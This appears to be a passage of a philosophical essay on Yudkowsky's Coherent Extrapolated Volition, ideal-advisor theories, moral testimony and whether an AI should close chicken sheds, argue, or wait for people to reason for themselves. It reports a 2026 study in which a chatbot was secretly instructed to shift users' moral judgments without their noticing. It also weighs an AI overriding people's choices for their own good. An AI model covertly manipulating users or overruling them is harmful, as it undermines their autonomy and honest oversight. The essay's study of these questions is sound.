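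- *Had grown up farther together:* the AI models a Fred who lives among other people and learns from them, not one who makes his decisions alone in a padded cell.
- *Converges rather than diverges:* if Fred's future depends on decisions he hasn't made yet, the AI leaves his options open and waits.
- *Cohere rather than interfere:* the AI acts on wishes that Fred and other people share. It doesn't simply count votes, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused wish of 60%.
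- *Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated:* if Fred wouldn't want his hatred of Steve to count, the AI leaves it out.
- *Interpreted as we wish that interpreted:* if wiser people would prefer a different procedure, the AI can rewrite this one or replace it.

An AI that followed these conditions would favor Ruth's wish to be a pianist over her wish for another video, provided that a better-informed Ruth still endorsed it. It would disregard her wish to be a pianist if she had it only because of her mother.

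### Why "stop" is easier to trigger than "do this"

Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far the AI can trust its extrapolation. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's volition is, as when Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is how much the volition contradicts itself, as when Fred would reject a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. At a short distance, Fred agrees as soon as he hears the explanation. At a medium distance, he needs a long education before the answer seems obvious. At a long distance, he finds it incomprehensible.

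All three should make the AI more cautious, especially about pushing people towards something. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't follow. He doesn't think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake today, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

A warning leaves people freer than an instruction does. If 100 futures are possible, a warning might rule out one, while an instruction to pursue one rules out the other 99. Yudkowsky therefore wants the AI to require more agreement to steer humanity into a narrow range of futures than to steer it away from one. If what people would want is too chaotic to extrapolate, he wants the AI to ask a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

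Yudkowsky partly changed his mind about these rules within two days of writing the essay. He worried that requiring compromise would make it too hard for people to replace the builders' first design with something much better. He still saw the rules as a description of a good world, but left open whether they belonged in the AI's starting instructions.

This caution makes stagnation harder to prevent. Our wiser selves could easily veto a plan to freeze everyone's values permanently. But development might also halt comfortably, through millions of pleasant evenings that nobody would want to veto. To prevent that, the AI might have to introduce Daniel to opera, and CEV demands strong agreement for positive steps of that kind.

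### Would people keep developing?

Yudkowsky designed CEV to include moral growth. He thinks some practice that seems normal today may be as bad as slavery, and he wants the AI to look far enough ahead to find it. His candidates include keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

His later restatement, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, appeared on Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas. It imagines ancient Greeks building a superintelligence. If they gave it their values, it would arrange glorious deaths in battle forever. An AI that kept updating to match their values would do better, but only if they changed their minds. With CEV, the AI would try to act on what they would have concluded if they had learned more and heard better arguments.

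CEV also makes it harder for an AI to succeed by changing what people want. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, which presents the idea as an account of what "right" means, compares moral judgement to counting apples. A pill that made you approve of murder wouldn't make murder right, just as a pill that changed how many apples you think are on the table wouldn't change how many there are. On this account, teaching Ruth to love her feed wouldn't count as success for an AI, because the standard is the extrapolated wishes of Ruth as she was before the AI changed her.

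The AI wouldn't run people's lives either. Yudkowsky guesses that people would want it to provide "emergency first aid" and leave humanity's own work to humanity. Beyond that, he would have it set only the few background rules he favours, which would no longer include ageing. But he wouldn't program the new rules in advance, because they are guesses and might be hard to remove. If people would want them on reflection, a good extrapolation should show that.

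He thinks people would eventually become wise enough for their actual decisions to match their volitions, and then they could simply vote. This depends on people becoming wiser, which might never happen in a society of people like Martin. The AI would then keep acting on what they would want if they were wiser.

### Infants and other people who don't want to grow up

A simpler design would extrapolate each person's wishes separately and give everyone their own result. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point, partly because of infants. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. The idea that babies should grow up comes from their genes and their parents, so an AI that looked only at a baby's mind wouldn't find it. If the AI extended the baby's abilities according to the baby's own wants, it might produce a "super-infant" that never became a human adult.

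A baby can lack any wish for the development that nearly everyone thinks it needs. Under CEV, other people's wishes for the baby also count, and most people would presumably want it to grow up. Yudkowsky isn't sure that they should get their way, and he imagines people in the 32nd century asking who we are to judge a super-infant's choice. But he prefers a collective procedure because people could later correct it by giving each mind sole authority over itself, while a procedure that began with separate authorities could never become collective.

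The same reasoning could apply to adults. Yudkowsky suggests that a future humanity might require minds below some level to grow before they choose their own path, much as we require six-year-olds to become 18-year-olds. If wiser people set that level high enough, Martin would fall below it, and the AI would have to make him develop against his will. Anyone who rejects a perfectionist AI as paternalistic could object to this one for the same reason, although humanity would set the standard instead of the builders.

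Yudkowsky opposes this sort of interference when one human does it to another. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people are bad at extrapolating each other's wishes and too eager to meddle. He believes a powerful AI needs different precautions, since granting Fred a wish that kills him wouldn't help him, even if Fred had ordered the AI to stop warning him.

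### A starting procedure

Yudkowsky means CEV to be an "initial dynamic", not a permanent government. It only has to be good enough to find out what procedure people would prefer. That might be a constitution, a different kind of AI or no AI at all. If people on reflection wouldn't want an AI to act on their extrapolated wishes, the AI should shut down in an orderly way. He also suggests that a "Last Judge" might review the predicted outcome before the AI acts, with the power only to approve or reject it. The builders could switch the AI off before its final launch, but they couldn't steer it towards their own ideals.

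The programmers would still have a great deal of influence. They would have to decide what "knew more" and "thought faster" mean in a working program, and Yudkowsky admits that different starting definitions might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standard.

He has become more cautious since 2004. In his restatement on Arbital, he presents CEV as a goal for builders who are extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence with a complicated target. He says a project's first such AI should have a limited task, and CEV might be a goal for the second. In a 2023 note, he adds that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't try CEV at all.

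The note concerns a proposal by Nick Bostrom for combining conflicting wishes, in which representatives of each view bargain in an imaginary parliament. If they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out a flaw in this. Suppose 1% of the members truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For an ordinary member, the lottery is then worth at most:

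0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

This is worse than nothing, so the other 99% would be better off giving up all their resources in exchange for a promise of no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use the lottery. He says people who can't reliably spot such flaws, possibly including himself, aren't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

### Would wiser people agree?

A common objection is that people might still disagree however wise they became. Yudkowsky expects many disagreements to shrink, because some rest on factual mistakes or poor reasoning, and others on impulses that people would like to lose. He also thinks that the wishes of two peoples who hate each other cancel out, while those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both wished everyone well, reinforce each other.

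Nobody has tested whether acting on people's wiser wishes would solve the problem, and expecting it to is fairly optimistic. Yudkowsky admits he has only an intuition that most people yearn to be better, and calls the reasoning behind it "worthless". He accepts that humanity might have no coherent set of wishes, and says the AI shouldn't force an answer in that case.

Partial agreement might be enough for many purposes. In an example from Arbital, nearly everyone would want an AI not to turn them into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the paperclip outcome and let people choose their own toppings.

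This is less reassuring for human development, because people might never agree on whether someone as contented as Martin ought to grow. Philosophers have thought about the question for centuries without settling it. If people's wiser selves were also split, the AI would leave Martin with his videos. CEV might therefore prevent only the kinds of stagnation that nearly everybody would regret.

Agreement could also be harmful if most people are selfish underneath. Yudkowsky worried in 2004 that 80% of people might vote for a rule that let anyone create conscious beings and torture them, since the rule wouldn't hurt the voters. He later proposed checking the result against the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to building the AI. This check could approve or reject the result, but not edit it. If the result was rejected, the AI would try again without the parts of people that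 would ignore everyone else's wishes if they had the power to. If the second result was rejected too, the AI would shut down.

### Who gets a say?

The AI extrapolates the wishes only of humans who are alive when it starts. Animals, conscious computer programs and people not yet born count only if wiser versions of those humans care about them. A critic can compare this to an AI that extrapolates only men's wishes, on the assumption that wiser men would care about women. Wiser men might well care about women, but it would be unreasonable to ask women to rely on that.

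Arbital gives three replies. First, if including animals is right, people's extrapolated wishes can include them later, whereas including them by mistake could be permanent. Second, extrapolated animals might want something terrible. Third, the project needs living humans' cooperation, and they could fairly complain if it left them out. The page acknowledges that the first two replies would equally justify extrapolating only the builders, so the case for leaving animals out depends largely on the third. That reply explains why humans might accept the arrangement, but not why an animal's interests should depend on human goodwill. Still, a small group that cared strongly about animals might be enough to protect them, if few other people strongly wanted to hurt them.

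A commenter on the page lists other ways of dividing influence, such as giving weight to everyone who has ever lived or to the people who would have existed in future generations. Future generations matter most when considering a lasting halt in development, because they would live in it. The wiser selves of people alive today might be content with a changeless world, and their descendants would have no vote in that first decision.

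### Does the order of learning matter?

Even a single person might have several extrapolated volitions. Suppose Daniel would find boxing brutal after studying opera for a year, but would find opera pretentious if he had taken up boxing first. Both versions of Daniel could then learn every fact about opera and boxing and still want different things.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a similar case about morality, in which a novel with no false statements or logical errors regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. If his wiser self has read everything, that self is an egoist. The altruist might reasonably regard the book as brainwashing, but after reading it he would say that it had opened his eyes. Carlsmith considers a test: distrust any influence that could have persuaded you of anything. But people become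 attached to whichever town they grow up in, and we don't usually call that brainwashing.

In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem, which an essay on the forum LessWrong, co-written by crazy88, applies to CEV. Perhaps you can judge some lives only by living them, and living one can make you unable to judge another fairly. The wiser self would then have to live each life, forget it before starting the next, and finally remember them all at once. Sobel doubts that someone who remembered them all could judge each life as it had seemed from the inside, and the process might drive that person insane.

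The essay's answer is another version of Bostrom's parliament. The AI would model many versions of Daniel who had developed in different ways and let them vote and make trades, so nobody would have to live every life. Sobel also objected that a person's ideal selves at different times would contradict one another. A comment on crazy88's essay replies that the only limit on the number of voices is how many the hardware can model.

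But the outcome depends on who gets the seats. If Daniel's parliament had nine opera lovers and one boxer, it would send him to the opera house. The essay also notes that if most of a person's possible lives would drive him mad, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad".

Yudkowsky would treat Daniel's case as spread, so the AI should leave both options open and wait. That avoids an arbitrary choice, but Daniel then gets no guidance from the AI about what kind of person to become.

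### Why listen to a wiser self?

The idea that your good depends on what a better-informed you would want is much older than CEV. crazy88's essay traces it back at least to Henry Sidgwick in 1874. The idea handles simple mistakes well. If you reach for a glass of bleach thinking it's water, a better-informed you wouldn't want to drink it.

The simplest version fails, though, because being fully informed can change what you need. If you want to see a film, you should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of you would already know and have no wish to look it up. In 1986, the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by defining a person's good as "what he would want himself to want" if he had full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Under this definition, the informed you would advise the ordinary you to look up the time.

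Connie Rosati, who called such accounts ideal advisor theories, doubted that a person must accept an adviser if full information has turned that adviser into someone very different. Sobel imagined an ideal self who, having known a far better existence, might see the ordinary self's life much as we would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the ordinary self would be better off dead. A commenter on Arbital suggests modelling only improvements that the person could reach with enough time and resources. The wiser self would then see the ordinary self as misinformed, and could recommend learning.

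Carlsmith thinks a person would need something like a galaxy-sized brain to know everything relevant. He imagines an even stranger adviser with such a brain, "galaxy Joe", whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain what is good about this world and says it probably isn't conscious. In the thought experiment, Carlsmith can create either that world or one of happy puppies playing in the grass. Galaxy Joe tells him that choosing the puppies would be a terrible mistake, but Carlsmith can't tell whether this is wisdom or the preference of an alien mind.

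Carlsmith thinks people's beliefs, values and habits of thought are too mixed together for an AI to add knowledge and leave the values unchanged. This makes it harder to decide what someone would want if they were wiser. He concludes that you can't always try to match the self you would become under ideal conditions, and that you also have to decide who to be, often right now. If he is right, there may be no fact about a wiser Ruth that settles whether she should become a pianist.

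CEV is less exposed to this than Railton's theory. As crazy88 points out, Railton was trying to define a person's good, so one clear counterexample could refute his theory. CEV only has to help an AI estimate what people value well enough to produce a good world. Yudkowsky also denies that CEV has any moral authority, and says he wouldn't have to change his opinion if it disagreed with him. Galaxy Joe is an extreme case of distance, so he could stop us from doing something terrible but would need much stronger support to make us build his machines. He might still veto the puppies, and we wouldn't understand why.

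### What would ants want?

A superintelligent AI might have options that no human has thought of, which makes them hard to illustrate. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer therefore puts humans in the AI's place. He imagines humans who serve ants, and asks what would count as serving them well by the ants' own concepts.

In Conitzer's first story, the humans do only jobs that ants can grasp, such as building bridges and killing anteaters. They never develop medicine, and a disease wipes out colonies while the humans carry on working. In a later story, the humans have spread across the galaxy to protect the ants from every danger, including the ageing of the sun. But the anthill is sacred and they may not alter it, so the ants stay on Earth, comfortable but unchanged. Conitzer wonders whether the ants might have liked to settle other planets, even if that meant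 slightly different anthills.

In another story, humans set up a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences to try to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, the Council decides that certain ants should travel at close to the speed of light so that they can watch other colonies develop at high speed, and engineers build the spaceships. The Council can't ask the ants whether this is right, and its members have many rival theories about how to interpret the ants' behaviour.

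Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand space travel would no longer be much like an ant. The Council might give up and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but it would then be acting on its own view of what is good for ants.

The gap between us and an AI may be much smaller. People can learn over generations, perhaps with an AI's help, and might come to understand most of what it knows. Conitzer finds this fairly plausible but doubts we can be confident of it, since physicists still have no good intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics after a century. He finds it more realistic that a dangerous AI would far surpass us only in certain respects, such as speed or engineering. Our own concepts might then still be good enough to guide it.

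Many of the questions people have about their own development don't require them to understand anything so remote. Ruth can picture herself at her keyboard fairly clearly, and Martin can picture himself having taken up woodwork. An AI could make a reasonable guess at what these possible selves would say and check it with Ruth and Martin as they are now. It couldn't do that when asked what humanity should become over the next million years, and a wrong answer there could last much longer than one person's habit of spending evenings on the sofa.

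## Can an AI do people's moral growing for them?

Suppose the AI correctly guesses what people would want if they were wiser. It could act on that knowledge while people stayed as they are. For example, suppose that wiser versions of nearly everyone would condemn raising chickens in crowded sheds. People slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, according to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, and most buyers give the sheds little thought.

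Having the right answer about the sheds, understanding why it is right, and having worked it out yourself are three different things. If an AI tells Ruth that the sheds are wrong and she believes it, she has the right answer. If it also explains how much the birds suffer for a small saving on dinner, and she could explain this to a friend, she understands the answer. Her neighbour Daniel worked it out on his own, after visiting a farm and arguing with himself for a year, though he and Ruth may now buy the same groceries.

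An AI that simply closed the sheds might not give people any of these goods. The chickens would benefit, but Ruth could go on wrongly believing that the sheds had been fine.

### A breathing space to grow up

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" includes a list of readers' questions. One reader, Samantha Atkins, objected that even a well-meaning AI would be "a solution outside of humanity", an alien gift to fix what people couldn't fix themselves. She asked why humanity shouldn't improve itself instead.

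Yudkowsky replied partly that humans would have built the AI to fix things, so he would call this humanity solving its own problems "on a highly abstract level". That settles who deserves the credit, but not whether people would grow. Parents who pay someone to write their son's essays have also solved a problem without teaching him to write. The better part of the reply is that the arrangement would be temporary, giving humanity "a breathing space to grow up".

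To leave people room for their own moral thinking, Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to argue with them or show them its reasoning. "We should invent our own philosophies," he writes. Otherwise people might one day consult their extrapolated selves and find that those selves know no method except consulting extrapolated selves. This is a problem for the design, because the AI is supposed to work out where people's own thinking would lead. If people stopped thinking about moral questions and the AI kept updating its model of them, it would have less and less to extrapolate.

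### Can people ignore an answer the AI has acted on?

Even if the AI stayed silent, its actions would reveal its answers. If the sheds closed one morning, and everyone knew that the AI acts only on what a wiser humanity would want, they could infer what that humanity thinks of the sheds. Ruth could still try to work out why, but she would already know the answer, like a student who has looked it up at the back of the book.

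Yudkowsky limits this problem by confining the AI to something like emergency first aid, which leaves most questions to people. But he also wants it to act early on regrets it can foresee: "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now." The worse a practice is, the stronger the case for treating it as an emergency. The AI might therefore settle the most serious moral questions before people do, and leave them to think through the minor ones.

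That may matter less than it seems. Nobody alive today helped to abolish slavery in the British colonies, yet many people understand why it was wrong. Ruth's grandchildren could understand the case against the sheds in the same way, if somebody made it. Abolitionists left behind many written arguments because they had to persuade people. If an AI emptied the sheds without first persuading anyone or explaining why, people would have less reason to write such arguments.

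So the reply to Atkins holds up fairly well for an AI that intervenes rarely and then hands control back to people, but much less well for one that keeps finding practices to end, because people would learn to wait for its next decision.

### What is wrong with taking someone's word for it?

Philosophers discuss a smaller version of this problem as moral testimony, which means telling someone that an act is right or wrong. Alison Hills's *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009) is the best-known case against relying on it. Her example is Eleanor, who has always enjoyed meat but realises that eating it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who says that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Most people wouldn't find it odd if Eleanor asked whether animals feel pain, but many find it odd that she lets someone else make the moral judgement.

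In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) explains what Eleanor lacks by treating moral understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why the sheds are wrong can follow an explanation and give one in her own words. She can draw the conclusion from the facts about the birds and, given the conclusion, supply the reasons. She can also do this for similar cases, such as pigs or farmed fish. People usually need practice to acquire these abilities, as they do to learn to swim.

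Hills argues that understanding matters because it helps people judge new cases correctly, and because an action has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the correct change just because someone told him to does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes up Hills's description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", rather than someone who merely has access to one.

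An AI that was always available would weaken the argument from new cases, because Ruth could ask it about fish as well. People would still have a safety reason to learn to judge new cases themselves, since otherwise they couldn't tell when the AI had judged one badly. The argument from moral worth also survives, but it concerns what people do, and if the AI closes the sheds, Ruth hasn't acted for any reason, good or bad.

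### Why deferring may be a duty

Sliwa (2012), in *In defense of moral testimony*, answers Hills with everyday cases. A couple planning a wedding wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more. They don't trust their own judgement because they would save money if it were fair, so they ask a friend. Sliwa thinks this is sensible. People also differ in skill at moral judgement, as doctors differ at reading X-rays, and a beginner may improve by relying on an experienced colleague. In her view, cases like Eleanor's trouble us for other reasons, such as ignorance of basic moral truths or controversy over the question.

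Her point about self-interest applies especially to the chicken sheds. People who like cheap chicken, and most of their friends, are badly placed to judge whether producing it is wrong.

David Enoch goes further in *A defense of moral deference* (2014). He argues that, other things equal, people have a duty to minimise their risk of doing wrong, and that this sometimes requires deferring to a moral expert. Suppose an AI is right about such questions 95% of the time and Ruth 70% of the time (invented figures). By insisting on her own judgement, she gets practice in moral thinking but raises the chance of a mistake from 5% to 30%, and the chickens bear most of that extra risk.

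Nick Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference, from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, applies similar reasoning to everything an AI might know. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's page *Principle of epistemic deference*, a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible. The argument is strong, but it only concerns having the right answer. A society could follow the principle perfectly without understanding any of the moral views it had adopted.

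The two sides are closer than they seem. Hills accepts that some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Howell's *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2014) allows that it may almost always be right to defer when finding out for yourself would be burdensome, and holds only that it would have been better to know without deferring. *Moral testimony pessimism* argues that relying on testimony is bad in one respect, but that other considerations can outweigh this. The blog post *testimony and moral understanding* (2013) adds that people who value understanding have no clear reason to disregard reliable testimony, since hearing the answer doesn't stop them from looking for the reasons.

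This suggests that Ruth should take a reliable AI's word about the sheds and then try to understand it. But if everyone deferred to an AI, a whole society might hold the right view with nobody in it able to explain why. Eleanor's case is different because her friend is a person. If the friend understands why eating meat is wrong, then at least one member of Eleanor's society does.

Almost everyone learns the moral truths they live by from others, just as they learn the laws of motion, and they don't seem much worse off for it. But a society needs some people who can reach new answers themselves, or it can't correct the ones it has.

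### Close the sheds, argue, or wait

An AI that knew it was wrong to raise chickens in sheds could close the sheds, argue against them, or leave people to work that out for themselves. For simplicity, the table assumes that all 70 billion chickens a year come from sheds, and that the number raised this way falls steadily to zero once people start to change. The lengths of time in the table are invented.

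| What the AI does | Chickens slaughtered before the sheds are empty | What people gain |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the sheds now | None | Possibly nothing, if they still think the sheds were fine |
| Argues, and persuades people over 10 years | 350 billion | The right answer, and understanding if they follow the argument |
| Waits while people work it out over 50 years | 1.75 trillion | The right answer and understanding, and for some the achievement of having reached it |

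Waiting is the best option for people's moral development but by far the worst for the chickens. It is tempting only because most people give chickens' interests so little weight. If the sheds held children, nobody would suggest leaving them there so that the guards could develop morally. Anyone who agrees that the practice is gravely wrong already accepts most of the case against waiting.

Closing the sheds at once also has a drawback, which is that it would impose on people a judgement they don't yet share and might find repellent. Yudkowsky observes that Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by the America of 2000, and that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. He takes this as a reason to doubt that people in the past should have a veto over the future. But people who had watched the AI overrule them might obey it without ever changing their minds,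 and if it later stopped intervening, they might reopen the sheds.

The AI might avoid part of this problem by making chicken meat without chickens, cheaply enough that nobody bought meat from real ones. No one would have to give up eating chicken or submit to a ban. But as with an AI that made sugar without slaves, people could stop farming chickens for meat while still seeing nothing wrong with it, and could later treat some other creature with the same indifference.

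Arguing looks like a reasonable compromise because it spares far more chickens than waiting and treats people as capable of being convinced. Its value depends on whether people come to understand the AI's arguments or just adopt its conclusion.

### How people respond to an AI's moral advice

Experiments give some reason to expect that people would just adopt an AI's moral conclusion. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), 1,269 people considered whether to sacrifice one life in a moral dilemma. Researchers gave them advice for or against it, with or without an argument, and attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The advice influenced people's judgements even when it gave no reasons, so an argument that accompanies advice may contribute less to persuading people than it seems to.

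In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), 53 people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot secretly instructed to shift their judgements and four others with a neutral chatbot. The persuasive chatbot made people stricter about some scenarios and more lenient about others, by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations. Two weeks later, the shifts had grown to between 1.0 and 2.1 standard deviations. The neutral chatbot didn't shift people's judgements. People didn't notice the attempt to persuade them, and rated both chatbots equally convincing.

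The group was small, so these large effects may shrink in a bigger trial, and people's judgments of how much punishment was deserved didn't change. But an AI that can push people in either direction without their noticing isn't necessarily giving them understanding, even when it pushes them towards the truth. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) also reports, from preregistered studies, that language models influence people's moral inclinations, though it didn't examine which kinds of people are most easily influenced.

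Present AI systems are also far from the reliable adviser that the philosophers imagine. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) kept the moral conflict in a story the same but changed how the narrator told it and how the researchers asked for a verdict. In many cases, the way the researchers asked determined whether the model blamed or excused the narrator. The paper also cites work in which some users rated such models' moral advice at least as trustworthy as a human's. Enoch's duty to defer to an expert doesn't apply to advisers this unreliable.

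### A long reflection

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and other permanent disasters, then take the time to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything it can't undo. He calls this second stage the long reflection. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), Will MacAskill doubts that it will ever happen in full but treats it as an ideal to approximate by keeping options open and letting societies try different ways of living.

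The idea resembles Yudkowsky's breathing space, except that people produce the answers. An AI might keep the peace and cure diseases in the meantime, but it wouldn't act on conclusions that people hadn't reached.

Closing the chicken sheds needn't wait for people to finish reflecting, because only irreversible choices have to wait. If people closed the sheds and decided after a century of reflection that the sheds had been fine, they could reopen them, having lost a century of cheap chicken. If they kept the sheds open and later decided that they had been wrong to, they could do nothing for the birds that had died. By the same argument, however, an AI could suspend many other practices, and people can reverse a suspension only while they can still imagine wanting the practice back.

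Even after a long reflection, most people would know its moral conclusions only by testimony. A few thousand people might do most of the thinking while everyone else got on with their lives and heard the conclusions later. But at least some people would understand the reasons, and these would be on public record, so Ruth could look them up or join the debate. In *Moral testimony: transmission versus propagation*, Hills (2019) distinguishes teaching that passes on second-hand knowledge from teaching that gives the learner first-hand knowledge, and a public debate leaves room for both.

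The economist Robin Hanson has objected that only something like a world government could hold everybody back for so long, and that it might not give up its power afterwards. An AI strong enough to hold everybody back raises the same fear. The proposal also depends on people wanting to reflect, and people like Martin, who is content with his videos, could spend the centuries without doing so.

### An assistant that only asks questions

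Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers suggest a more modest role for AI in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). Their assistant would question a user, supply facts, and point out vague ideas and faulty reasoning, but leave the conclusion to her. It might ask Ruth what she thinks a hen can feel, or whether she would keep a dog that way. Lara and Deckers reject an AI that makes moral decisions for people. They also reject one that calculates what a user should do from her stated values, because she would never have to examine those values.

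Questions can lead people too. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates gets an uneducated boy to discover how to double the area of a square, supposedly by questions alone. But Socrates knows the answer and draws the helpful diagram, and the boy mostly agrees with him. An AI that already knew what a wiser Ruth would think could lead her to that view just as easily, and she would believe she had reached it herself.

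Researchers have begun to try such assistants. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants spent seven minutes with an AI instructed to ask questions without directing them, and then discussed a policy in groups of three. Others spent the seven minutes writing answers to fixed questions about what they thought, what they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. A third set watched an unrelated video. The comparison with the written exercise matters most, because if fixed questions work as well, people don't need an AI to help them reflect.

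*Ethics Training Agents* (2026) put AI systems into group discussions of ethics, one as a facilitator and others as participants with their own opinions. People reported that the AI kept them on topic and made the stages of the discussion easy to follow. One participant said it talked too fast for them to fully process the points being made, though its summaries helped. Another thought it was most valuable for brainstorming. These are people's own impressions. A discussion that runs smoothly and on time may also leave little room for awkward digressions that could change someone's mind.

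There may also be some understanding that no conversation can provide. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, a later article by Sliwa, criticises Hills for leaving out the importance of first-hand experience. Daniel may have learned something from standing in a shed that Ruth won't learn from questions about hens. An assistant could suggest that she visit a shed herself.

An assistant that asked questions would probably change minds more slowly than one that argued, and the chickens would keep suffering in the meantime. Questioning is better suited to issues where nobody suffers during the delay, such as whether people should alter their brains so that they never feel bored. It also works only if people are willing to answer, and an AI that gave Martin what he wanted would let him end the conversation after one question.
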